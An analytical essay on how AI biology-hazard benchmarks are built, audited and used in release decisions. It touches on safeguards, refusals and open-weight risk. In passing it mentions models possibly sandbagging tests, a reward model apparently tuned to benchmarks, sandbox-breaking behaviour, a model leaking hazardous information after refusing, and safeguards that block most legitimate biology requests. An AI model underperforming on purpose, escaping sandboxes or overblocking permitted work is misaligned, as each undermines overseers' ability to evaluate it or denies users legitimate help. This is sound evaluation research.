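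### Checking only the disputed questions

Expert time is expensive, so auditors often use models to choose which answers the experts review. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach for a test that asks which dictionary meaning a word has in a given sentence. A panel of models picked out suspicious answers, three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, and any change needed the support of two. The project changed 211 answers and removed 56 questions that had no good answer. The best models now score around 95% on the corrected test, and the three leading families of models are too close to rank.

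This method finds errors with little reviewing, but rechecking only the disputed answers inflates the models' scores. Suppose a model matches the key on 80 out of 100 questions. Experts review the other 20, decide that the model was right on eight of them, and raise its score to 88. If the key was also wrong on five of the 80 questions where the model agreed with it, the model's true score is 83. Philippov and colleagues mention an earlier project, on a different language test, that also reviewed a control sample.

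AI models that review the answers can also be misled by bad sources. An agent that searches for evidence may find the slides that misled the pharmacy question's writer and approve the wrong answer. It may also reject a correct answer because most of the papers it finds repeat a common mistake.

Human reviewers also disagree with one another. The three lexicographers' agreement was 0.537, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. They were working on the hardest cases, and the dictionary often splits meanings so finely that competent readers can't apply the distinctions reliably. Agreement rose when the researchers merged similar meanings. A statement in a multiple-response question is likely to divide virologists too if it depends on a fine distinction.

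The rule for combining reviewers' opinions can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each object to 10% of sound questions by mistake, independently of one another. If one objection is enough to count an answer as wrong, a perfect key appears to be about 27% wrong. If two are required, it appears to be about 3% wrong. Requiring two objections also misses more real errors. If each reviewer spots 70% of them, requiring one objection catches about 97%, and requiring two catches about 78%.

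### Finding wrong keys by statistics

The RAND team used item response theory to find questions that still distinguish between the models, but the method can also help find suspicious answers in the key. Stronger models should be more likely than weaker ones to match the key on a sound question, so if they are less likely to match it, the key may be wrong.

The version used by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gives the chance that a model matches the key as

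P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1, so P moves from c for very weak models towards d for very strong ones. On a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0. They flag the question if the version with d set to 0 better explains the models' answers.

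They tried this on about 21,000 questions from seven tests, using the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong answer in the key. Of all 874 flagged questions, 81% had a wrong answer in the key or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged questions. A much simpler method, based on how often the ten strongest models' answers differ from the key, did almost as well: 91.5% of its top 200 questions had a wrong answer in the key.

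These results, including the 95% figure, are weak evidence about the keys of a specialist biology test like VCT. Land and Bikel decided which keys were wrong by having GPT-5.4 weigh up the judgements of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake, the method will flag a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag. GPQA was the test in the study most like VCT, with graduate-level science questions that need an expert to judge, but Land and Bikel assumed that all of its keys were correct.

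The method also can't detect an error that every model shares with the key, because it needs the models' answers to differ. Before fitting the formula, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which all the generative models gave the same answer. For most of these questions, that answer matched the key, and some of the matching answers could be wrong.

Land and Bikel also trace errors in answer keys to how test makers build questions. For example, some test makers deliberately add a flaw to one of two answers and key the other as correct, even if it is worse in other ways. ProtocolQA questions put the error in a protocol rather than in an answer, which should reduce the problem.

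One reward model, a model that developers use to grade other models' answers during training, agreed with 78% of the wrong keys the method had detected, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land and Bikel suspect either that its training data overlapped with the tests or that its developers had tuned it too closely to them. This may be the most useful finding for interpreting high scores, because it means auditors can use a list of probable errors to identify models whose scores are inflated.

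SecureBio could probably apply the statistical method to VCT with little extra work, because its dashboard already covers several years of models. Analysing each statement separately would work better, since one disputed statement is easy to miss among six sound ones. This would produce a list of questions for virologists to review.

### What these rates would do to a score

The ceiling formula from the discussion of the authors' mistakes gives a highest fair score for each estimate for Humanity's Last Exam. The last column below shows how often a model that scores 75% must be right on the correctly keyed questions if it never shares the authors' mistakes.

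| Review | Answers counted as wrong | Score ceiling | Accuracy needed for a score of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers, all subjects | 15.4% | 84.6% | 89% |
| Makers, biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% | 91% |
| The same, counting any single objection | 25% | 75% | 100% |
| FutureHouse, biology and chemistry | 29% | 71% | impossible |

The same score can therefore leave room for improvement or show that something is wrong, depending on how many of the keys are wrong. If FutureHouse is right, even a model that answered every sound question correctly would need to give the key's wrong answer on at least 14% of the questions with wrong keys to reach 75%. The answers that FutureHouse found open to interpretation could further lower the score a model can reach by answering correctly. If a perfect solver matched the key on only half of them, it would score about 60%.

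These percentages don't necessarily apply to the hazardous-knowledge tests. If 18% of the answers in WMDP's key were wrong, for example, o1 would have had to match more than a quarter of those wrong answers to score 87%, even if it got every other question right.

VCT's error rate is probably below 29%, because its reviewers checked the answers and its filter was much milder. But each question has seven independent statements, so errors in just 2.8% of the statements would make the key wrong on 18% of the questions, and errors in 4.8% would make it wrong on 29%. Assuming again that GPT-5.5 never shares the key's mistakes, its 52% score would then mean that it answered about 63% or 73% of the correctly keyed questions right. On the same assumption, the virologists' 22.1% would become 27% or 31%, so the model would still be well ahead.

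SecureBio could replace these guesses with a measurement by having three independent virologists review each of 100 questions chosen at random from the original 322. If about 18% were faulty, the estimate would be accurate to within six or seven percentage points. If the reviewers had 15 to 30 minutes per question, as the virologists did in the original baseline, the review would take 75 to 150 hours of expert time, plus time to settle disagreements.

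## What a score can support in a release decision

An audit of VCT's answer key would show how far to trust the scores, but developers release new models every few months and have to use the scores they have. The simplest argument for releasing a model, called the inability argument, is that tests show it can't do the dangerous task. The leading models' scores on VCT and WMDP are now too high to support that argument.

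### The inability argument, step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker without specialist training would need certain knowledge to carry out the threat.
2. The test covers a fair sample of that knowledge.
3. The model scores below a threshold that any model with the knowledge would pass.
4. The model therefore lacks the knowledge and can't give the attacker the help.

The first two steps don't depend on the model's score. The third fails when the model passes the threshold, which leaves the argument without a conclusion. Passing doesn't show that the model *can* help an attacker, because that would require the knowledge to be sufficient as well as necessary. The laboratory trials so far haven't settled whether it is sufficient.

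The argument still works for weak models. The novices tested by Zhang and colleagues scored 5.1% on VCT using only the internet. A small model that scored 3% in a fair test would probably add little to their practical knowledge of virology, and its developer could reasonably use that score as evidence for releasing it.

A score of 15% would be harder to interpret. It is below the virologists' 22.1% but about three times the novices' score, and a novice might learn a good deal from such a model. A developer who uses the expert average as the threshold assumes that only a model as good as an expert can help, which nobody has shown. AI Frontiers argued against waiting for scores far above the expert average, but even the average may be too high a threshold for clearing a model.

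### When the threshold is near the ceiling

Errors in the answer key make a threshold less reliable, especially a high one. Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 85% on a test. Suppose also that 18% of the test's keyed answers are wrong, the rate that Humanity's Last Exam reports for its biology, chemistry and health questions. A model that is always right would score 82% and not trigger the safeguards. A weaker model that is right on 90% of the correctly keyed questions, and gives the keyed wrong answer on 70% of the others, would score 86.4% and trigger them.

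Lowering the threshold to 40% reduces the problem but does not remove it. A model that is right on 45% of the correctly keyed questions, and never repeats the key's errors, scores about 37%. The developer clears it, although it would have exceeded the threshold with a flawless key. The errors lower this model's score by about eight points and the perfect model's by 18, making both look safer than they are.

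Once a model has passed the threshold, a saturated test can't show its developer whether the next model is more dangerous. With the same faulty key, a model that is right on 95% of the sound questions scores 77.9%, and one that is right on 99% scores 81.2%. The second model makes a fifth as many mistakes on those questions but scores only about three points higher. If the first model also matches a fifth of the key's errors, its score rises to 81.5%, above the second model's.

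### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic could not rely on the inability argument when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its policy reserved a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain weapons such as a pandemic virus. Anthropic applied these protections to Opus 4 as a precaution. It didn't claim to have shown that the model could give such help, but it wrote, in a passage that Ho and Berg quote, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

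This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It must add safeguards unless it can show that the model is unable to help, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A high exam score can support this decision because it only has to remove a reason for confidence that the model can't help, but the developer can't use the score to decide how strong the safeguards should be.

The exams were only part of the evidence. Ho and Berg count ten biological evaluations for Opus 4, including a trial in which people planned how to acquire a weapon with and without the model. Anthropic had set the threshold at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which could be reached only if scores can go above 100%. Anthropic didn't say whether they can. Ho and Berg complain that outsiders have to take such results on trust, but they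 still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding the protections.

### Refusals that look like ignorance

The third step of the inability argument holds only if the score reflects the model's knowledge. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some exam questions resemble them. If the marking program counts a refusal as a wrong answer, the score will understate the knowledge of a model that refuses questions it could have answered correctly.

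In an extreme case, SecureBio found that Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and over half of those on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), two exams modelled on VCT. GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT questions. On the HPCT questions they answered, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 both did better than GPT-5.5, which refused almost none.

If refusals were marked as wrong, Opus 4 would score under 10% on HPCT, compared with about 31% for the experts. Someone who saw only Opus 4's score might clear the model, which Anthropic had been unable to do.

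The usual correction is to score only the questions the model answered, but that can leave too few for a precise score. The July 2026 version of HPCT has 100 questions, so a model that refused 90% of them would answer only ten. If it got 70% of those right, the luck of which questions it answered could move its score by almost 30 points either way. The answered questions probably aren't typical either, because models tend to refuse the ones that look most dangerous.

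A lower refusal rate still leaves a wide range of possible scores. Suppose a model refuses 35% of the questions on a test and gets 70% of the rest right. Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 45.5%, if it got all the refused questions wrong, to 80.5%, if it got them all right.

A better method is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. According to its system card, the safety report published with the model, refusals lowered the results on several tests, so some of the published scores come from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safety training. Even that version refused or did poorly on a small share of the dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

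A model that refuses a request may still reveal the hazardous knowledge. On one of SecureBio's computer-based tasks, GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but even then it usually submitted a partly correct answer. On other tasks, it declined the request and offered a safer alternative, then gave information that would have met the original request. A refusal rate can therefore exaggerate how well a model is protected, and a score lowered by refusals understates what the model knows.

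The way testers collect answers can also lower a score. Reflection AI tested its model Beam on the chemistry part of WMDP by checking which of the letters A to D the model considered most probable straight after the question. Beam couldn't work through the problem first, which probably lowered its score of 62.4%. Reflection describes that score as limited capability. The comparison with other models is fairer, because Reflection tested them all in the same way. The highest-scoring model, GLM-5.3, got 78.2%.

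A model might also answer badly on purpose during a test, and its score alone wouldn't reveal this.

### Anthropic's two thresholds in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its system card for Mythos 5.1, a model crosses the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people who have, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second, CB-2, if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a *new* weapon.

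VCT is one of three automated tests that Anthropic uses for the first threshold. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 and several earlier models as though they do. It already has the matching protections in place, including real-time filters on requests and security against model theft. A higher VCT score would therefore change nothing at this threshold. A very low score might, but leading models no longer score that low.

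For the second threshold, Anthropic still makes an inability argument. It decided Mythos 5.1 doesn't cross it because the model had weak new ideas and poor strategic judgement, misjudged technical matters, and made mistakes that took expertise to notice. Most of this evidence comes from experts who worked with the model or graded what people produced with it. Anthropic also ran automated tests, including an RNA sequence design test that 57 people had taken, but it doesn't list VCT or WMDP among the tests for this threshold.

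An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but considers the evidence thin. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in some evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also finds no sign that Anthropic asked an independent group to check the decision.

The review also suggests that the RNA test may have underestimated the model. People were told to spend two to three hours on the task, which would cost $300 to $750 at the hourly pay assumed in the review. The model was allowed about $50 worth of text. Models often do better on hard problems with a larger allowance, so using this test to argue that the model lacks the ability has the same weakness as using an exam on which it refused many questions.

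Neither threshold is defined by a number. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it again decided that the model didn't cross the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report had scored above three out of ten for feasibility, so the decision may well be right. But an outsider can't tell whether 20 days, or a feasibility score of five, would have changed it.

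The definitions can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the company's policy changes. A company may have good reasons to revise a definition that turned out to be vague, but if it revises its thresholds while its models improve, it should show how earlier models would have fared under the new ones.

### Safeguards in place of inability

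Because Anthropic no longer argues that its models lack the knowledge to help with known weapons, it has to control who can use that knowledge. It sells the same model in two forms, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while biomedical research organisations have to apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

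The safeguards burden legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, partly because people with bad intentions can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 did, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

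A knowledge exam can't check that claim. It can show that the model behind the filters has extensive virology knowledge, which is a reason to have filters, but testing the filters requires trying to get around them. A release decision of this kind depends more on the results of those attempts than on whether the model scores 50% or 60% on VCT.

Other large developers also combine several kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations alongside outside research, expert advice, experience with models already in use and incident investigations. This is sensible, but it makes it hard to tell how much any one score counted. In 2025, Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Those percentages count every evaluation equally, though, and a company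 might give one trial with people more weight than five exams.

### Why Reflection rated Beam "Limited"

Filters on a company's own servers don't protect an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the release of one such model on 16 October 2026, and Reflection's safety report is dated 5 November. The model had therefore been available to download for almost three weeks before outsiders could study the evidence. Reflection had done at least some of the testing earlier, since its trial with novices used a pre-launch version.

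Beam scored well above the experts on all three tests that SecureBio built in the VCT format. The table shows Reflection AI's results for Beam and 12 other open models.

| Test | Questions | Experts | Beam | Best other model | Beam's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT-V2, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% | joint 3rd of 13 |
| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61% | 60.7% | 1st of 13 |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8th of 13 |

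Reflection nevertheless rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons. Under its framework, this means that the model doesn't materially help attackers against defenders, or materially add to existing threats, *compared with similar open models*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026) points out that the rating doesn't mean Beam poses no danger.

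All 13 models beat the experts on HPCT, so outscoring the experts doesn't set Beam apart from models people can already download. The expert scores therefore play almost no part in the decision. This is called a marginal-risk argument because it is based only on the risk that one more model adds.

Other companies argue the way Reflection does. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines reports that outside testers of its open model, Inkling, found no capabilities that would meaningfully raise the risk beyond that of existing open models. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company chooses a set of comparable models as a reference when it begins to assess a new one.

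### The case for comparing with existing models

If Reflection had withheld Beam, an attacker could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which scored four points higher on VCT-V2 and almost the same on HPCT. Withholding Beam would have denied legitimate users a model and done little to hinder attackers. Outside researchers can also study the weaknesses of open models, which even people worried about the risks tend to accept as a benefit.

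The tests are well suited to comparing models. Reflection ran the 13 models on the same questions with the same marking, so errors in the answer key should affect them similarly. The scores show that Beam isn't far ahead of the others, even without knowing what a score of 52% means in a laboratory. Each model took HPCT's 100 questions three times, and Beam's lead was about one answer out of 300.

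Beam also refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests on a SecureBio test of refusals. Only one model refused more, and ten of the 13 refused 35.9% or less. A casual user who doesn't modify the model would probably get less help with dangerous requests from Beam than from most of the alternatives.

### The case against

The comparison shows that Beam is about as dangerous as the models already available, but it doesn't show how dangerous those models are. If GLM-5.2 could help someone start a pandemic, Beam probably could too, and Beam would still be rated "Limited".

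The standard also rises with each release. Suppose every new open model scores three points above the best existing one, and every developer considers three points immaterial. After ten releases, the best open model is 30 points better, though no developer has reported a material increase in risk. Nothing in the argument limits how far these small steps can add up. Something like this chain already exists, because Thinking Machines compared Inkling with earlier open models, and Reflection then compared Beam with models including Inkling 1T. Beam didn't raise the standard much, since it scored below Inkling 1T on both VCT-V2 and MBCT.

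*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers decide how openly to release a model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks in context, with several levels of openness between fully closed and fully open. Under such a scheme, the fact that thirteen models outscore the experts might be a reason to examine all of them more closely rather than a precedent for releasing similar models.

Mistakes are also harder to correct with open models. Hendrycks, Henderson and colleagues point out that people can modify these models freely and use them without oversight, and that their spread is irreversible. If a laboratory trial next year found that models with Beam's scores help novices a great deal, Anthropic could tighten its filters the same day, but Reflection couldn't recall the copies of Beam that people had already downloaded.

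Beam's refusals are weak evidence of safety. Thinking Machines writes that refusals aren't a lasting safeguard in an open model, because users can train them away, so it assessed the risk with modified versions of its own models. Reflection includes refusal results among the evidence for its rating, but doesn't separate refusals from wrong answers on VCT-V2, HPCT or MBCT. On World Class Biology, Beam refused 4.9% of the questions, the second-highest rate of the 13 models. If it refused the same share on HPCT, it got about 64% of the remaining questions right, and its lead over the other models would probably be a little larger than the table suggests.

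Another similar model can add risk that an exam doesn't measure. Reflection says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many comparable models need to run. That helps ordinary users, but it also lets people with cheaper equipment get the same knowledge.

Reflection's trial with novices gives the rating some support. Uplift normally can't be measured without a group that has no model, and the trial had no such group. But nine of the ten people who used Beam scored zero for their plans, so a group without a model couldn't have done much worse. The result for the comparison model, Kimi K3, is less reassuring because one of its ten users scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. With only ten people, the true share who would get that far could be anywhere from well under 1% to over 40%. Given that result, Reflection is too confident in concluding that neither model gives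 novices material help.

A marginal-risk argument would be stronger if the developer compared each new model with a fixed set, such as the open models available at the start of 2025, and announced in advance how large a lead would stop a release. Small gains from one model to the next would then add up, and eventually a model would exceed the limit. Its developer could no longer justify a release by comparison with other models and would need evidence about what the model helps people do.

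## Ways to measure knowledge beyond the question writers' own

A limit on how far a new model may lead a fixed set of older ones works only if the test can still measure a lead. To make that possible, some test makers write harder questions with help from rarer experts, which gives models room to improve. Others take the answer from an experiment, the history of a sample or a computer program, so that a model can get credit for being right where the experts are wrong.

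### Rarer experts

World Class Biology is SecureBio's attempt at the first approach. Its 96 questions are grouped into 46 research scenarios, and SecureBio says the subjects include experimental design and inference from one species to another. Donoughe's colleague Ben Mueller says the aim is to detect when a model can stand in for a scientist with rare, specialised expertise.

PhD-level biologists averaged under 15% on the test, so scores initially had plenty of room to rise. When Reflection AI ran 13 open models on it in 2026, Kimi K3 came first with 47.9% and Qwen 3.8 Max second with 43.4%. One of the three models that marked the answers was Kimi K2.6, an older model from the same family as Kimi K3. It may have favoured answers that resemble its own, but it had only one of the three votes.

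The room for higher scores on this test is already shrinking. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% in the summer of 2026, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies about 59% for GPT-5.5, more than the 53.2% SecureBio found in April, so the April figure may understate the finished model's score. On VCT, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, only two points above GPT-5.5. Either VCT no longer registers much of the improvement, or the new model improved more in rare knowledge than in practical virology.

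Mueller calls World Class Biology the biology analogue of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, so a model can get close to a perfect score even on questions at the edge of human ability. The score also suggests that FrontierMath's answer key is nearly free of errors, because a model that hadn't seen the key could hardly match it so often if many of its answers were wrong. Mathematicians can prove their answers, whereas the World Class Biology key depends more on judgement, so scores on it may stall well below 98%. SecureBio would then have to find out whether the models or the key were wrong.

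Harder questions also make the expert baseline less useful. If hardly anyone knows the answer to a question, the average biologist's score mostly shows how rare the knowledge is. The comparison that matters is between the model and the few people who know the subject. The two questions on which one expert beat GPT-5.5 come closer to this, because both were in that expert's own field, but they are far too few to show anything.

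The old limit also returns, because the questions still can't measure what a model knows beyond the specialists who wrote them. SecureBio could look for even rarer experts, but their answers would be harder to check. Replacing old questions, as SecureBio did in VCT-V2 and the makers of HLE-Diamond did for Humanity's Last Exam, doesn't remove the limit either.

More review can make the answer key more accurate. OpenAI built LifeSciBench, a set of 750 research tasks, with 173 scientist contributors, 453 expert reviewers and 19,020 marking criteria, or about 25 per task. If 2% of the criteria were wrong and the errors were independent, about 40% of the tasks would contain at least one error. With partial credit, though, a wrong criterion would lower a good answer's mark only slightly. The criteria still come from experts, so careful review can only bring the test closer to what the profession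 believes.

### More realistic tasks

LABBench2, the 2026 successor to LAB-Bench, gets most of its difficulty from realism instead of rare knowledge. It has 1,912 tasks, and nearly a third of them are built from 101 figures and 100 tables, each used in three ways. In the easiest version, the model gets an image of the figure. In the second, it gets the whole paper and has to locate the figure. In the hardest, it gets only the question and has to find the paper too. Laurent and colleagues found that scores fell from each version to the next.

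This makes LABBench2 a better guide to whether a model can help with research, because real researchers have to find their sources. But a patient biologist with the right paper open could answer most of these questions. A model that improves on them has become better at searching and reading, and its score is weak evidence about whether it knows anything the question writers don't.

One group of 150 tasks clearly shows how the question writers' knowledge limits a test. Medical researchers who review the evidence on a question often exclude some studies and write down why. The model gets the research question and an excluded study, and has to say why a panel of experts excluded it. The panel's reason is the right answer, so a model that instead pointed to a more serious flaw the whole panel had missed would lose the mark.

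Another 414 tasks, about a fifth of the total, concern DNA sequences, and many have a large number of correct answers. In one type, the model must propose short pieces of DNA that would let a laboratory copy a given stretch of a longer sequence. Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that simulate the copying and check whether the proposed pieces would work, so a design can pass even if no biologist had thought of it.

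### Nature as the judge

Donoughe would take this idea much further, with tasks that are too hard for experts to do but whose results people can still check. His two examples are finding a new mathematical proof and predicting the outcome of an original experiment. Biology suits the second kind of task because living things are so complicated that scientists will never run out of outcomes to predict. Running the experiment then shows which predictions were right. He says SecureBio is putting a good deal of effort into this and that the work is promising so far, but he gives no results.

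A made-up example shows the difference from an ordinary exam. A baker makes 20 doughs with different flours and leaves them overnight in a cold kitchen. Several bakers and a model each predict which dough will rise the most, and in the morning someone measures the doughs with a ruler. The person measuring needn't know anything about baking, and if all the bakers share a mistaken belief about rye flour, they all get the answer wrong.

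Biologists have long used measurements in this way. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) mentions CASP, a competition in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins and organisers check the predictions against unpublished structures. ProteinGym, another test, compares predicted effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. No expert could supply those answers from memory. But both tests cover a narrow kind of task, so a high score on either is weak evidence of general skill in biology.

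Answers based on measurements can still be wrong, because someone may mislabel a sample or a result may be a fluke. But nothing in particular would lead a model to predict these errors, so they lower everyone's score without rewarding a model for sharing the experts' misconceptions.

An answer key made from published experiments can still reflect some of the profession's beliefs. Researchers who get a surprising result tend to suspect a mistake and repeat the work, while those who get the expected result are more likely to write it up.

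### Predicting experiments that are already in print

The largest test of this kind so far, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), has 405 questions drawn from studies published after 31 March 2025, half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. The solver reads a description of the experiment and of what the researchers measured, then predicts the result. Some questions have three or four options, some need a written answer, and some need a number within a range the question's writer considers acceptable.

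Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26%. A separate group of experts, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own specialties and got about 20% right. These scores are very low. Multiple-choice questions make up 40% of the test, so if each has one right option, guessing on those and getting everything else wrong would earn between 10% and 13%. The weakest model scored only slightly higher. The best model beat the experts by about six points, but some of that lead may be luck because it was the highest of 15 scores.

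The experts were much better than the models at judging which outcomes they could predict. They rated each question from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was to answer without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered impossible to about 80% on those they considered very feasible. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The models were more accurate on questions that the human experts had rated as feasible, so some outcomes were easier to predict, but the models' own ratings didn't identify them.

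For a scientist choosing which experiments to run, knowing which answers to trust matters more than a few points of accuracy. An adviser who is right one time in five is useful if they know when they are right, but close to useless if they always sound equally sure, because the scientist would then have to run every experiment anyway.

The ratings also hint at how high anyone could score. Experts averaged 20% overall, with 80% in the top category and at least 5% in every other, so they can't have put more than about a fifth of the questions in the top category. They evidently thought most outcomes were hard to predict from the descriptions alone. A much better scientist, human or machine, might predict many of them, or the descriptions might leave out details that decided the result. Nobody knows the highest possible score on a prediction test, because it depends on how predictable the world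 is as well as on errors in the answer key. The advantage over an exam is that experts' beliefs don't determine that maximum.

Experts can also improve a model's predictions. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the models background facts that experts had chosen, accuracy rose by about three points on average. When the models wrote their own background facts first, accuracy usually fell. The models' knowledge already included over 70% of the experts' facts, so they often had the relevant knowledge but failed to identify it as relevant.

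SciPredict therefore provides little evidence that models have knowledge beyond the experts' own, but it could detect such knowledge. A model that scored 60% would triple the experts' score, which it couldn't do by giving the same answers they did. The newest models in the study, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now several releases old, so the study's scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

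### Questions that the whole panel failed

Anthropic found a way to write questions that experts can't answer but that have answers known for certain. BioMysteryBench, published in April 2026, has 99 questions about real biological data. One task is to identify the human organ that cells came from, using measurements of gene activity in single cells. Another is to work out which of several people's DNA sequences belongs to the mother of a particular person. The answers come from how the researchers obtained the samples or from separate laboratory tests, so nobody has to work them out from the data.

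Question writers can ask about a dataset whose answer they know because they know how the data were produced, even though they might not be able to work it out from the data alone. To make sure that the data contain enough information to answer the question, Anthropic required each writer to submit an analysis showing that the relevant signal is there. Checking for that signal is much easier when the writer already knows what to look for.

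Up to five specialists tried each of the final 99 questions, and 76 were solved by at least one of them. Anthropic initially had 27 questions that nobody on the panel could solve, but it found that four were broken and kept the other 23. Those four were about 4% of the original 103 questions but 15% of the unsolved ones. Selecting questions that test-takers fail raises the share of faulty ones, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam.

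The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, got 30% of its attempts right on the 23 questions that the panel had failed to solve. Anthropic gave every model five attempts at each question, so reliable solutions can be distinguished from lucky ones. The older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the questions the panel had solved and 23.5% on the other 23. Judging from the published percentages, it solved nine of the 23 at least once. It solved four of those nine in at least four of the five attempts, and another four only once or twice.

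Those occasional successes are weak evidence that a model can work out something a panel of specialists couldn't. A model that guesses at random among ten plausible answers each time has about a 41% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. The four reliable solutions are better evidence, though there are only four and Anthropic was testing its own model.

Opus 4.6 seems to have had two advantages over the specialists. It combined its knowledge of many published papers with an analysis of the data, where a person would have had to search and merge several databases. This resembles the earlier case of the restaurant and its baker. When it was unsure, it also tried several methods and chose the answer they agreed on, which specialists could do too.

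Genentech and Roche independently reached similar results with CompBioBench, a set of 100 computational biology tasks that also each have a single known answer. They released it while Anthropic was finishing its article. Opus 4.6 scored 81% on the whole set and 69% on the hardest questions.

These tests avoid errors of opinion by asking only about facts that somebody recorded. Anthropic illustrates the reason with metformin, a common diabetes drug that works better for some patients than for others. In 2011, researchers reported a genetic variant that predicted the response. A later study of people at risk of diabetes found no such effect, and an analysis that pooled five groups of patients then concluded that the effect was real but smaller than first reported. The accepted answer to an exam question about that variant would have depended on when somebody wrote the question. A question about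 which organ some cells came from doesn't have this problem, but answering it is also fairly different from making the discoveries that scientists most want to make.

BioMysteryBench also has a ceiling, but nobody knows exactly where it is. Some questions may remain unsolved by any person or model. The question writer's analysis shows that the signal exists, but not that anyone could find it without knowing the answer, so Anthropic can't tell an impossible question from an extremely hard one.

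### Letting a program mark the work

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests what models can do with software instead of what they can recall. In two of the three tasks the model designs DNA, and in the third it writes instructions for a laboratory robot. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run programs, read the results and try again. A program then checks the finished work against a list of criteria, such as whether the robot would measure out the right volumes, and gives partial credit.

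The experts spent 175 hours on the tasks. They had doctorates in biology or equivalent industry experience, and had programmed in Python for at least two years. They could take up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished. Their average scores were 33% and 22% on the two design tasks and 20% on the robot task.

Every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so on one of the design tasks, though it refused more than half of the attempts there. Models scored lower, between 39% and 78%, on the other design task, which has no published method. That range covers only four of the eight models, because three refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%. Even with those scores missing, the models were strongest on the tasks that had published methods.

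Liu and colleagues doubt that the experts' scores reflect their real ability. Biologists would normally do such work with a dedicated design tool or by hand, and several experts lost marks through programming mistakes. The experts' abilities also varied widely. On one design task, Opus 4.6's perfect score beat only 11 of the 12 experts, so the twelfth must also have had a perfect score, even though the experts averaged 33%.

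A program's criteria are also only as good as the biology behind them. To check whether the robot task reflected real laboratory work, the team had an OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, write instructions for a real robot. A person told the model where the materials were, sent it webcam photographs and passed on any error messages. The team sequenced the results and confirmed that all three runs had joined the DNA correctly.

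Three successes out of three is encouraging, but a method that works only 30% of the time would succeed in all three attempts about once in 37 such sets, so the true success rate is very uncertain. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulation, probably because the person kept returning error messages until the instructions ran. In the simulation, the model had to check its own work and didn't always do so. The written score therefore understated what the model and a helper could do together, the opposite of what happened in the trial with novices.

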